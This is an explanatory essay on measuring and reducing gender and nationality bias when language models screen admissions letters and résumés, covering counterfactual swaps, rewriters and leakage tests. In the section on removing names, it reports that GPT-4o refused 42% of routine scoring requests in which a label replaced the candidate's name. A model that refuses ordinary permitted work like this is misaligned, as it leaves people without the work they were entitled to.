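A model that writes freely can also change more than it should. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that a model asked to insert a demographic signal may add a stereotype, and recommends that people check a sample of its output. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues had a person review every swapped profile. The review found occasional errors, including altered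 technical terms and changes to the gender of someone other than the candidate.

The amount of editing depends on the language. "I am an experienced consultant specialising in cloud infrastructure" is the same for a man and a woman. In Jouanneau and colleagues' French example, every word changes when "un consultant expérimenté spécialisé" becomes "une consultante expérimentée spécialisée".

### Comparing the two scores

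To measure the bias of a scoring model, *h*, a tester gives it both versions of every application and averages the difference:

bias = average of [*h*(male version) − *h*(female version)]

A positive result means that the model favours men. Social scientists call this method a correspondence experiment and have used it to study human decision-makers for at least fifty years.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues applied the method to eight language models of the time, using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and masked details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Because an applicant's college might have revealed the original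 identity, they replaced it with one of three similar Texas universities.

To check that the changes had worked, the researchers asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended identity. The models rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones.

A measured bias near zero can mean that gender doesn't affect a model's output, or that the two versions hardly differ. Jouanneau and colleagues tested 11 models that rank freelancers for a project, using 669 gender-swapped profiles in five languages and a pool of 4,019 candidates. In English, the swap moved a profile by less than half a place on average. In French, it moved profiles by an average of 106 to 525 places, depending on the model, though most of this movement was far below the positions a recruiter would look at. In Dutch, no model showed any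 measurable shift, probably because the swap had changed very little of the text. A tester should therefore report how many words changed as well as the bias.

The test also misses bias that works through cues the swap doesn't change. As Gaebler and colleagues point out, a system that deletes names and pronouns before scoring would pass, even if it inferred gender from the rest of the file and penalised women.

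### Training on both versions

Adding swapped copies to a model's training data is called counterfactual data augmentation. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced it under that name. If D is a collection of texts *x* with correct answers *y*, and *c* is the operation that swaps gender, the enlarged collection is:

D ∪ {(*c*(*x*), *y*)}

Each copy keeps the original answer. For admissions, every letter appears once as a man's and once as a woman's, with the same decision.

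Suppose a programme admitted 30 of 70 men and 6 of 30 women. In the original letters, "she" predicts rejection. Adding an opposite-gender version of each letter gives 100 male and 100 female letters, with 36 admissions in each set, so "she" no longer predicts the outcome. But suppose "delightful" appeared only in 15 of the women's letters, three of which led to admission. After augmentation, it appears in 30 letters, six of which led to admission. That is a success rate of 20%, compared with 39% for letters without the word. A model can still learn to give letters containing "delightful" a lower score, so augmentation removes the penalty for explicit gender cues but not for implicit ones.

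Lu and colleagues tested augmentation on a model that works out which words refer to the same person. They measured its bias by how much more readily it linked an occupation to "he" than to "she", or the reverse. Augmentation reduced the bias by 66%, and the model's F1 score rose from 67.2 to 67.4. Removing the gender direction from the word vectors reduced the bias by 32%, and the two methods together reduced it by 83%.

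They swapped words using a list of pairs, and used grammatical labels to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his". To avoid errors such as "King Elizabeth", they left gendered words alone when these referred to a named person. But a recommendation letter names its subject, so this rule would leave most of its gendered words unchanged. *It's All in the Name* (2019) proposed swapping first names too. According to *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023), the 2019 paper paired male and female names that were similarly common and similarly specific to one gender.

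Adding gender-swapped copies of texts can double the training data, and careless swaps add nonsensical sentences to it. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example "he has hot flashes because of menopause".

### Adding a known bias to admissions scores

Real records don't show how much of a gap between men and women comes from prejudice, so Isley and colleagues added a bias of known size to real scores. They used 1,112 applications from the 2025–26 admissions round of a master's programme in public policy. Each contained a résumé, transcripts, three letters and short essays. Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20, with most between 10 and 17.

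The researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then made a biased set by adding a random amount, averaging *b* points, to each man's score and subtracting a similar amount from each woman's. They repeated this for values of *b* from 0 to 2.5.

An OpenAI model converted the documents into embeddings of about 1,000 numbers per applicant. The researchers added some structured data, but not gender, and trained a regression model to predict the biased scores. They then used male and female versions of the same applications to measure the regression model's bias.

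They proved a formula for the result. Let π be the probability that an applicant is a man, judging only from the embeddings. A model trained on the biased scores learns to add the bonus it expects, which is *b* for a man and −*b* for a woman:

expected bonus = *b*π − *b*(1 − π) = *b*(2π − 1)

If a switch from the female to the male version raises π by some amount, the expected bonus rises by 2*b* times that amount. Therefore:

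bias = baseline + 2*b* × average of [π(male version) − π(female version)]

The baseline is the bias of a model trained on the officers' original scores. The average difference in π measures how strongly the embeddings reveal gender, and here it was 0.912, or 91.2 percentage points. The baseline was −0.67, so the model favoured women when nobody had altered the scores. For *b* = 1:

bias = −0.67 + 2 × 1 × 0.912 ≈ 1.15

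The model scores the male version of an application 1.15 points higher than the female version. The biases that Isley and colleagues measured matched the formula almost perfectly.

The two terms can also cancel out. At *b* = 0.37 the bias is almost zero, so a test with paired versions would detect no problem, even though the model was trained on scores that were biased against women.

To see how this would affect admissions, the researchers imagined admitting the top 20% by predicted score. As *b* rose, the share of women among those admitted fell, reaching almost zero at *b* = 2.5. The average true score of the admitted group also fell, because weaker men were replacing stronger women.

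Isley and colleagues suggest that the negative baseline may come from missing information rather than favouritism by the officers. The embeddings may miss something that the officers value and that is more common among the women, such as certain details of academic performance. The model would then use gender as a substitute. When the researchers added detailed measures of each applicant's record, the baseline bias almost disappeared, which supports this explanation.

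Redaction would make the measured bias zero, but a model could still apply much of the penalty because gender remained predictable from the redacted files. The AUC for predicting gender fell only from 99.6% on the originals to 81.2%. With *b* = 1, a redacted file's expected bonus is −0.4 points if it looks 70% likely to be a woman's and +0.4 if it looks 70% likely to be a man's.

### Why averaging penalised women

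Averaging works on a model that somebody has already trained. The model scores both versions of an application, and the final score is a weighted average:

final score = *w* × *h*(male version) + (1 − *w*) × *h*(female version)

A man and a woman whose files differ only in the swapped words get the same final score, so the measured bias is zero. The weight *w* can be ½, or it can be based on each group's probability, as in a method described in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025).

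The method has worked fairly well on tables of data, where a swap means changing one entry. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) tested it on three standard datasets about income, reoffending and credit. The method reduced the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions by up to 38%, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original models'. Most of the gap remained even in the best case, probably because the other columns also differed between the groups.

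In the admissions study, averaging generally did better than redaction, but it still penalised women. The model trained on the officers' unaltered scores gave female versions 0.67 points more than male ones. If it gives a woman's application 14.00 as written and 13.33 in its male version, her final score with equal weights is about 13.67, a third of a point lower than her original score. A man whose female and male versions get the same two scores gains a third of a point. If the 0.67 points were a proxy for real strengths that the embeddings had missed, averaging removes the credit for them.

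Changing the weight *w* would hardly help. If the two versions differ by about the same amount for every applicant, changing it raises or lowers everyone's score equally and doesn't change the ranking.

Averaging also keeps the full penalty on implicit cues such as "delightful", which appear in both versions.

### Scoring listed criteria instead

Isley and colleagues recommend replacing the embeddings with scores on their list of 396 criteria. A language model scores each application on these criteria, and a regression model uses those scores to predict the officers' overall score.

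| Subject | Criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academic record | 335 | Grades in calculus or microeconomics |
| Recommendation letters | 39 | Strength of endorsement |
| Essays | 14 | Clarity, answering the question |
| Work history | 8 | Seniority, years in each sector |

Such a system has nowhere to record "she" or "delightful", but "delightful" could still affect the language model's rating of how strong the endorsement is.

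The researchers compared this system with ordinary embeddings, embeddings of redacted files, averaging, and a combination of ordinary embeddings and criteria. At every level of *b*, the criteria produced the most gender-balanced group of admitted applicants and the highest average true score. Swapping an applicant's gender barely changed the predictions.

The criteria were also best at predicting the true scores, though not the biased ones. The officers had based their scores almost entirely on information the criteria covered. Once a model had that information, the rest of the text mainly helped it predict gender, and therefore the artificial bonus. An office that chose the model that best reproduced its biased past decisions would therefore have chosen one that had learned the bias.

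Explicit criteria can help human readers too. *Can Rubrics Reduce Grading Bias*, an article from the education association ASCD, describes an experiment in which teachers graded a child's story that mentioned a brother named either Dashawn or Connor. On a vague scale, teachers who saw "Dashawn" were 4.7 percentage points less likely to rate the writing at grade level. When teachers used a scoring rubric, the difference nearly disappeared.

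The admissions result comes from one programme and one year, and its bias was artificial, a bonus that depended only on gender. A prejudiced reader might instead penalise only mothers, or give women less credit for technical work.

Treating the officers' scores as correct also favours the criteria, because the researchers wrote those criteria with the same programme's staff. Criteria that reproduce the officers' judgement will do well even if that judgement is poor. The researchers also compared the admitted groups' grades and standardised test scores, with similar results, but grades are among the criteria.

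The list took a lot of work to produce. The researchers studied the programme's guidelines, watched officers evaluate applications and took part in committee discussions. They then checked the language model's scores by hand where these disagreed with people's scores. A small department may not have the resources to do this, and a programme in physics would need a different list. Scoring by criteria also gives the committee numbers instead of a letter, so an office that wants people to read what the referee wrote still needs a rewriter.

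### Changing an applicant's nationality

Nationality is much harder to swap than gender. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) discusses the idea that race is a "bundle of sticks", or a set of attributes, and that an experiment can change only some of them. The same is true of nationality, so a tester has to decide which attributes to change.

Suppose a tester wants an American version of a Chinese applicant to a physics programme. The file mentions a university in Nanjing, marks out of 100, an English test and a medal from the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad. If the tester changes only the name, to "Emily Johnson", the file now describes an American who did all her schooling in China and took an English test. Such a person could exist, but a reader might react more to her unusual background than to her nationality.

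A full swap needs an American university with an equally good physics department and a competition that is equally hard to win. The tester also has to convert the marks and remove the English test. Each choice can make the American applicant slightly stronger or weaker, and the tester may then mistake the effect of that difference for bias.

The university is the hardest part. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared scores for imaginary applicants from MIT and from universities in Chile, Colombia and Ecuador. In its first experiment, the universities differed in ranking as well as country, so a lower score could reflect either. A second experiment addressed this problem.

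In *Why Do Skilled Immigrants Struggle in the Labor Market?*, Oreopoulos (2009) sent about 6,000 invented résumés to employers in Toronto, varying the details that indicate nationality separately. About half of the universities on the résumés, both Canadian and foreign, were in the top 200 of the same world ranking. Where possible, the résumés listed the same job description at the same multinational company and changed only the city, for example from Toronto to Mumbai.

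| Name | Degree and experience | Employers asking for an interview |
|---|---|---|
| English | Both Canadian | 16% |
| Chinese, Indian or Pakistani | Both Canadian | 11% |
| Chinese, Indian or Pakistani | Foreign degree, Canadian experience | 10–11% |
| Chinese, Indian or Pakistani | Both foreign | 5% |

A tester who swapped only the name would report a gap of 5 points, while one who swapped everything would report 11. The larger gap includes the effect of employers' doubts about foreign experience, which may be partly reasonable. Applicants from Britain did about as well as Canadians, so the gap also depends on which nationality the tester chooses.

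Languages raise a similar problem. Speaking Mandarin is a skill as well as a cue to nationality, so the American version should arguably list another language. But *Small Changes, Big Impact* also tested résumés that differed only in the languages listed, for jobs with no language requirement, and the outcomes still varied by language. *Beyond the Name* (2026) listed only English on all 620 of its résumés, including those suggesting Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese backgrounds. This isolates the other cues but omits a language that many such applicants would mention.

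Some testers avoid these choices by changing very little. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) signals origin only through a name or a line such as "Origin: Asia". This keeps the qualifications equal, but real applications reveal nationality in many other ways.

A tester can also exclude combinations that make no sense. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes a survey about imaginary immigrants in which only those from Iraq, Sudan or Somalia could be fleeing persecution. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) explains that the measured effect then applies only to the remaining combinations. An essay about leaving Aleppo at fifteen has no plausible American version, so a tester would have to drop it, and the remaining applications couldn't show how readers treat refugees.

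## Testing whether the attribute is hidden and the useful content survives

A rewriter has to pass two tests, one of whether the rewritten letter still hints at the person's gender and one of whether it still contains what the committee needs. Both are necessary because a rewriter could pass the first by deleting everything or the second by changing nothing. Comparing a reader's responses to male and female versions of the same letter measures how the reader responds to gender, so it can't replace either test.

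Testing for leakage comes first because it needs only computing time and the office's own records, whereas the best tests of content need human readers. The tester should decide in advance which results would count as failure. Duong and colleagues, who compared ways of removing signs of a person's sex or occupation from texts, wrote down their predictions and the result that would make them drop the claim before each run, and they report the predictions that failed.

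### Training a fresh classifier

The tester needs letters that the rewriter never saw during training. Elazar and Goldberg found that adversarial training hid race less well in new tweets than in their original data. A fresh classifier was right 59.7% of the time on the new tweets and 56.0% on the original data.

The tester rewrites these letters and divides them into a training set and a test set. All the letters about one applicant should go into the same set. Otherwise the classifier may match an applicant's project to the gender paired with it in training, which would look like leakage but wouldn't help anyone infer a new applicant's gender. The tester then trains a new attribute classifier on the rewritten training letters, because the rewriter has learned to defeat the classifier that guided the rewrite.

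The tester should also train the same kind of classifier on the original letters. If it can't detect gender there, its failure on the rewritten letters isn't evidence that the rewriting hid gender. Duong and colleagues required an AUC of at least 0.80 on the unedited text before interpreting one of their tests, and a collection of court judgments scored below that.

Accuracy needs the base rate beside it, or a figure like the 63% in the residency letters, where always answering "male" would score 69%, can pass for leakage. AUC avoids that problem but still varies by chance. If *m* letters for women and *n* letters for men reveal nothing about gender, the standard error of the AUC is:

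√[(*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)]

If a classifier can only guess gender at chance, the standard error of its AUC is 0.058 with 50 letters for each gender, so 95% of tests would give an AUC between about 0.39 and 0.61. With 800 letters for women and 1,200 for men, the standard error is 0.013, and the range narrows to 0.47 to 0.53. An AUC of 0.52 from 100 letters is therefore weak evidence that the letters hide gender. A sensible requirement is that the whole 95% confidence interval fall within a set range, such as 0.45 to 0.55.

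Evidence of merit can predict gender. If a programme admitted men more often, a classifier could guess gender better than chance just by recognising strong applications. Elazar and Goldberg created this problem in their data by making 80% of the positive tweets male and 80% of the negative ones female. They then trained and tested the fresh classifier on balanced data, so that it couldn't guess gender from sentiment alone. An admissions office can do the same by using equal numbers of admitted and rejected applicants of each gender. An office that wants full independence should also test the unbalanced letters, since it needs to remove the correlation between merit and gender too.

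### Using more than one kind of classifier

A rewrite can hide an attribute from one kind of classifier but not another, so the tester should try several and report the highest leakage. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations*, tested whether a classifier could still identify which source a text came from. Masking 19.2% of the tokens made a word-count classifier only 18.6% less successful. Their own rewriter reduced that classifier's success by 73.2% and a neural network's by a similar 70.6%.

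One of the classifiers should be a language model that is asked for the applicant's gender or nationality. Duong and colleagues trained a word-count classifier on edited descriptions of medical cases, and it predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of about 0.62. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.72 to 0.74 without that training. It can use general knowledge, for example that a pregnant patient is almost certainly female. After the team's own editing program had run, about a third of the cases that still revealed sex to GPT-4o-mini contained a sex-specific medical term. A trained classifier is still necessary for cues like "Fachkraft", which can be detected only by comparing many texts.

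The question put to the language model must specify which person it is about. In the court judgments, GPT-4o-mini's AUC for sex was 0.98 for the first person named and 0.32 for everyone else, because the model tended to assign the first person's sex to the others. Pooling the two groups gave 0.53, which wrongly suggests that sex was almost perfectly hidden. In a recommendation letter, the first person named may be the referee rather than the candidate. The order of the possible answers also matters, since models tend to favour the first option when they have little evidence. The tester can ask every question twice, once with "male" first and once with "female" first, and average the probabilities.

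### From sentences to whole letters

Some rewriters, including DEPEN, work on one sentence at a time, and it is tempting to test them that way too. Suppose a classifier is right about 55% of sentences and men and women are equally common. That sounds close to guessing, but a letter may have 30 sentences. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least 16 of the 30 guesses are right is:

Σ C(30, *k*) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45³⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 16 to 30

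C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* guesses are right. The sum is about 0.645. A 15–15 tie has probability 0.124, and a coin toss settles half of such ties correctly, so a majority vote is right about 71% of the time (0.645 + 0.062). For an applicant with three such letters, the vote covers 90 sentences and is right about 83% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. If a letter about a man describes his work in a nursing home, several sentences may mislead the classifier in the same way. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the vote would be no more accurate than a single sentence, at 55%. But a classifier that reads the whole letter can do better than a majority vote, which gives a sentence about "her husband" the same weight as "We met in 2015".

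The sentence score isn't enough to calculate the true figure, so the tester has to run the classifier on whole letters, and preferably on everything the committee will see about an applicant. If the letters exceed the classifier's length limit, the tester can either use a model with a higher limit or split each letter into parts and train a second classifier to combine the results.

### Static and adaptive attackers

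Privacy researchers distinguish two kinds of attacker. A static attacker trains a classifier on ordinary text and applies it to the rewritten text. An adaptive attacker first runs the rewriter on the training text, so the classifier can learn which cues survive rewriting.

An office can create an adaptive attacker without malicious intent. If it trains a screening model on past applications that it has put through the rewriter, the model can learn the surviving cues and will use them if they help to reproduce biased decisions.

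Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes (2026), in *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution*, tested both attackers on two collections of 10,000 online reviews. One recorded the reviewer's gender, and the other contained reviews by ten prolific authors. The rewriting method adds random noise to the vector for each word or phrase, then substitutes the word or phrase whose vector is nearest to the result. With medium noise, one rewrite of "Great website, products and customer service!" was "anthemic help create, and products or services!"

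The table gives the attackers' F1 scores, averaged over five ways of dividing the reviews into phrases.

| Noise | Gender, static | Gender, adaptive | Author, static | Author, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 72.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Low | 65.1 | 65.5 | 72.8 | 88.8 |
| Medium | 49.0 | 57.8 | 30.8 | 81.4 |
| High | 44.2 | 56.7 | 14.6 | 77.5 |

With high noise, the static attacker did little better than chance at identifying the author among ten people, while the adaptive attacker still scored 77.5. The gap grows as the text changes more, because the text becomes less like the data the static attacker's classifier was trained on. The static attacker can therefore score low even when the rewrite still contains clues to the author.

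The same noise seems to have destroyed the useful content of the reviews. A classifier that predicted whether a review was positive scored 87.8 on the original reviews but 48.1 after the heaviest rewriting, with the same score in every training run. A classifier that always answers "positive" would get that macro F1 if 93% of the reviews were positive. The training may have failed for some other reason, but these scores suggest that the rewriting removed the opinion while leaving the author identifiable.

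### Swapping cues for the opposite sex

Even an adaptive test can give a bad rewrite a good score if the tester counts wrong guesses as evidence of privacy. Duong and colleagues, for example, replaced cues to a patient's sex with their opposites in medical cases taken from exam questions. They used GPT-4o-mini's guesses to compare this swap with a version that redacted the same cues.

Their main score compares *p*, the probability that the model gives to the true answer after reading the text, with π, the probability that it gives without any text:

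leakage = (*p* − π) / (1 − π), with negative values set to zero

If π is 0.5 and the text raises *p* to 0.9, the leakage is 0.8. If the text leaves *p* at 0.5, the leakage is zero. If the text convinces the model of the wrong answer and *p* falls to 0.1, the formula gives −0.8, which is also set to zero. A model that is confidently wrong therefore gets the same score as one that has learned nothing.

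| Measure for patient's sex | Redaction | Opposite-sex cues |
|---|---|---|
| Average leakage score | 0.495 | 0.241 |
| Model's accuracy | 68% | 26% |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Distance of AUC from 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The swap was the most private of the eight versions of the text the researchers compared, by both leakage score and accuracy. But given the rule, the model could still recover the true sex with about 80% accuracy.

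A reader who is wrong 74% of the time about a question with two possible answers must be responding to something in the text that depends on the true answer, so the text still contains information about the attribute.

The AUC makes this visible without knowledge of the rule, because reversing the scores turns an AUC of 0.18 into one of 0.82. The tester should therefore measure how far the AUC is from 0.5 in either direction:

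|AUC − 0.5|

This measure is 0.32 for the swap and 0.24 for redaction, so the sexes are easier to tell apart after the swap than after redaction. The swap ranked sixth of the eight versions, and one of the two below it was the text before any of these edits.

Even this measure can't detect a program that gives each applicant a gender at random, which could bring the AUC close to 0.5 while giving half the applicants the wrong gender. The tester can detect this by counting the letters that noticeably move a model's prediction in either direction. Duong and colleagues counted any change of more than 0.05 from the prediction made without text. The swap moved the prediction in 98% of cases, but redaction also moved it in 90%. Redaction moved it towards the truth in 63% of cases and away from the truth in 27%.

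If an office publishes its editing rules, or outsiders can work them out, the tester should include them in the question to the language model. This may make little difference to the result for ordinary edits. When Duong and colleagues described each method to GPT-4o-mini, the description lowered the model's confidence in the true sex for every edited version except the swap.

### Comparing predicted decisions

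Once a rewrite has passed the leakage tests, the tester can check whether its useful content survived. A classifier that predicts the outcome can test this only if it beats the base rate on the original letters. It is unclear whether the classifier in the 2021 comparison of rewriting methods did. If a classifier doesn't beat the base rate, the tester should leave this test out, because a classifier that learned nothing from the originals can't measure what the rewrites lost.

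If the classifier is good enough, the tester trains another on rewritten letters and compares the two predictions for each applicant. Average accuracy can hide most of the change. Here is an invented result for 1,000 applicants:

| | Rewrite predicted correctly | Rewrite predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Original predicted correctly | 560 | 90 |
| Original predicted wrongly | 80 | 270 |

Accuracy falls only from 65% to 64%, but the prediction changes for 170 people. Some of these changes are due to chance, because two classifiers that start from different weights will disagree about some applicants even if both train on the original texts. The tester should measure that disagreement first and subtract it from the total.

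The tester should also count the changes separately for women and men. Suppose 100 of the 170 changes concern women, with 70 going from admission to rejection and 30 the other way. Of the 70 changes for men, 20 go from admission to rejection and 50 the other way. Total predicted admissions fall by only 10, but women lose 40 and men gain 30. The rewriter may have weakened the women's letters, or it may have removed an unfair advantage. The predictions can't show which, so someone has to read the letters whose predictions changed.

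### Why past decisions are a poor target

If past decisions were biased, text that leaks the attribute can score higher on agreement with them. Suppose a committee admitted the best 40 of 100 men but only the best 20 of 100 equally able women. A classifier that picked the best 40 men and the best 40 women would match the committee's decisions for 90% of applicants, while one that could also detect gender could match all of them.

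In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) build test cases with known answers instead of using past decisions. The answers follow from two rules. If one candidate has every relevant qualification that another has and at least one more, a valid screener should prefer that candidate. If two candidates have the same relevant qualifications, the screener should treat them as equal.

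They started with 186 job advertisements and used language models to write a résumé that met all the requirements of each job. They made weaker copies by removing some of the required qualifications and stronger copies by adding some that the employer merely preferred. For the equal pairs, they reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and added different signs of race and gender to the two copies. They checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with small errors. One of the models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the stronger candidate in 96% of the unequal pairs.

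An office can test a rewriter in the same way. It takes real letters, makes a weaker copy of each, in which, for example, "found the error" becomes "helped to correct the error", and rewrites both versions. A reader or language model then picks the stronger letter in each pair. If the picks are correct for 96% of the original pairs but only 80% of the rewritten ones, the rewriter is blurring differences that matter. For the equal pairs, the office can rewrite male and female versions of the same letter, which should be judged equally strong.

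This test covers only pairs of letters where one is clearly stronger. It can't show whether a rewriter has changed the relative strength of a letter that praises teaching and one that praises research, since neither has all the strengths of the other.

### Checking what the letter still states

A more direct test checks whether the claims in each version of a letter follow from the other version. A natural language inference model can do this automatically. It classifies a statement as entailed by a text, contradicted by it or neither.

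Duong and colleagues used a version of this test but left out every sentence that contained a cue to a protected attribute. That suited their purpose of detecting damage to the rest of the text. In a recommendation letter, leaving out these sentences would exclude most of the important ones, including "she found the error". The tester can instead replace the explicit cues in each original sentence and then test the neutral statement.

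Entailment models make many mistakes, so the test needs a control. Even before any of the editing methods had run, the model judged that the medical texts entailed only 72% of the sentences tested. For the court judgments, the figure was 31%, because markers that replaced names confused the model. A raw score of 71% would therefore be excellent for the medical texts. The fairest comparison divides each score by the control:

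| Version of the medical texts | Sentences entailed | Share of control |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 72.0% | 100% |
| Neutral replacements ("they", "sibling") | 70.6% | 98% |
| Blanks in place of cues | 66.1% | 92% |
| Full paraphrase | 46.7% | 65% |

Language models used as judges also need to be tested on unedited text. Duong and colleagues asked three models which facts a passage still stated and whether it contained language errors. Two of them failed on unedited text. GPT-4.1 found only 67% of the known facts, and GPT-4o-mini reported errors in 24% of passages, compared with 26% after editing.

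Performance on a later task is a less sensitive measure of whether useful content survives. GPT-4o-mini answered 73% of the medical exam questions correctly before editing, and no editing method changed that figure measurably, although the methods differed widely in how many sentences they preserved.

### Asking people to rate the letters blind

The office can use an entailment model to check that a letter still mentions a discovery, but the model is poor at measuring how enthusiastic the letter sounds. For that, the office needs readers who don't know which version they have.

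The human test by Duong and colleagues is a good model. Three volunteers compared 60 original passages with three edited versions of each, shown in random order and without the names of the methods. They scored each version from 0 to 2 for how much content it kept and from 1 to 3 for grammar. One passage in seven was an attention check. The volunteers agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 for content and 0.92 for grammar, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

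The more selective method scored 1.94 for content, while one that replaced every listed word with a broader term scored 1.70. The volunteers mainly objected to changes such as "clinic" to "workplace" and "army" to "public servant". Replacing cues with neutral words kept slightly more content than blanking them out but produced more grammatical errors.

For recommendation letters, the main question for readers should be how strongly the referee endorses the applicant, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 10. Each reader should see only one version of a letter. The comparison version should be the original with neutral names and pronouns, because readers who see "she" might rate the letter differently for that reason alone. This version can't hide gender completely, since words like "delightful" remain.

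The office should compare the change in women's ratings with the change in men's, in case edits such as "adorable" to "praiseworthy" raise only the women's. It should also check the spread of ratings. If ratings ran from 3 to 9 before the rewrite and from 7 to 9 afterwards, the rewriter has inflated the weak letters.

### A results sheet

The invented results below are for two rewriters, A and B, tested on 800 letters for women and 1,200 for men. Brackets show 95% intervals.

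| Test | Requirement | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, classifier that guided the rewrite | None (for comparison) | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| AUC, best fresh classifier on whole letters | Interval within 0.45–0.55 | 0.51 (0.48–0.54) | **0.68 (0.66–0.70)** |
| AUC, language model | Interval within 0.45–0.55 | 0.49 (0.46–0.52) | **0.38 (0.35–0.41)** |
| AUC, language model told the editing rules | Interval within 0.45–0.55 | 0.51 (0.48–0.54) | **0.66 (0.64–0.68)** |
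| Letters that move the model's guess by over 0.1 either way | At most 20% | 12% | **58%** |
| Outcome accuracy (originals 68%, base rate 55%) | At least 66% | 67% | 69% |
| Predictions changed, women / men (8% from retraining alone) | At most 12% each | 10% / 9% | **21%** / 11% |
| Stronger letter chosen from built pairs (originals 96%) | At least 93% | 95% | **84%** |
| Statements still entailed, as share of control | At least 97% | 98% | **91%** |
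| Change in blind rating, women / men | Within 0.2 points | −0.1 / −0.1 | **+0.6** / +0.1 |

A passes and B fails, with the failures in bold. B would have looked better on the guiding classifier and outcome accuracy alone. Its AUC of 0.38 suggests that it often swapped one gender for the other, which the language model could partly undo once it knew the rules. B's outcome accuracy may be higher than on the originals because its edits made gender easier for the outcome classifier to use, and gender helped predict the programme's past decisions.

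## What hiding the attribute does to actual decisions

A rewriter can pass all of these tests without changing who is chosen. Hiding gender corrects nothing if readers already treat men and women alike, and it removes an advantage if they favour the group that the office wants to protect. Researchers have looked for these effects in language models that screen résumés and in people who make real decisions.

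### Removing the name from a screening model's input

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested the simplest kind of redaction, removing the name. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to convert 60 real American résumés to the standard Japanese format, then put 12 male and 12 female names on each in turn. Five language models scored every version from 1 to 10 for two jobs, such as finance manager and secretary. The researchers ran the test with the name, with the name and an instruction to ignore it, and with the name removed, for a total of 43,200 requests.

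With names visible, the female versions scored 0.16 points higher on average. The instruction reduced the gap by only 0.02 points, which could be chance. In a comparison without GPT-4o, removing the name eliminated 0.135 points of a 0.139-point gap.

This last result was inevitable because, as Hoffstedde and colleagues point out, the male and female versions differed only in the name and were identical without it. Any remaining gap had to be random. The models were surprisingly inconsistent, giving different scores to identical requests about 17% of the time, even at the setting meant to make their answers repeatable. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.57 points, more than three times the gender gap. Random variation could therefore matter more than gender to a single candidate, although it would favour neither gender across many candidates.

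Hoffstedde and colleagues left GPT-4o out because it refused 42% of the requests in which a bracketed label had replaced the name. An office that replaces names this way needs to check that every candidate receives a score. A phrase such as "the applicant" might not trigger refusals, but the researchers didn't test one.

The effect of names can also be very small. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) audits a CV-sorting tool that is already in use. Swapping the names on 300 CVs for ones suggesting other genders and ethnic groups moved scores by about 0.6 points out of 100, roughly as much as changing the phone number. At most one CV entered or left the top group. Masking the candidates' affiliations had about twice the effect. The institutions were invented, so the prestige of real ones would probably matter more. The audit also found that the tool's redaction missed names with a middle initial,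 leaving "Ada K. Lovelace" unchanged. After a repair, the tool removed 96.6% of surnames.

The group that benefits from removing names depends on the model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 percentage points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or neither gender. Removing names would therefore have helped women with GPT-3.5 Turbo and men with some of the newer models.

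### Cues that remain without a name

The Singapore study, *Small Changes, Big Impact*, begins with résumés that have no names, which is where the Japanese study ends. The researchers generated 100 résumés for real job advertisements and added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote 40 versions of this section for each résumé, five for each combination of four ethnic groups and two genders, making 4,000 variants in all. The details were deliberately stereotyped, such as Mandarin and a robotics club for a Chinese man.

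Gemini 3 Flash scored a macro F1 of 0.97 when identifying ethnicity from the whole section, but only 0.13 when the researchers removed the languages. For gender, it scored 0.47 with languages alone, rising to 0.77 with activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

The researchers then tested 18 models as screeners in two ways. In direct comparisons, a model chose between a variant and the same résumé without the extra section, or declared a tie. In the scoring test, a model rated each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job. Résumés suggesting Chinese or white candidates generally did best, and those suggesting Malay or Indian candidates did worst. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points in both tests. In the scoring test, men also ranked above women within every ethnic group.

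The ethnic groups ranked in a similar order in jobs dominated by men, jobs dominated by women and mixed occupations, so the ranking probably isn't explained by activities such as a robotics club, which might be a legitimate advantage for some jobs. When only the languages differed, the résumé with Chinese languages won most often in all four models tested, though the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 13.3 in another.

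The Japanese and Singapore results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Hoffstedde and colleagues put male and female names on the same text, so any hobby or phrase that suggested a gender appeared in both versions and couldn't contribute to the gap. The Singapore team removed the names and varied the text. A real résumé contains both kinds of cue, and an AI that helped write it may have added more, so deleting the name removes only the bias that comes from the name.

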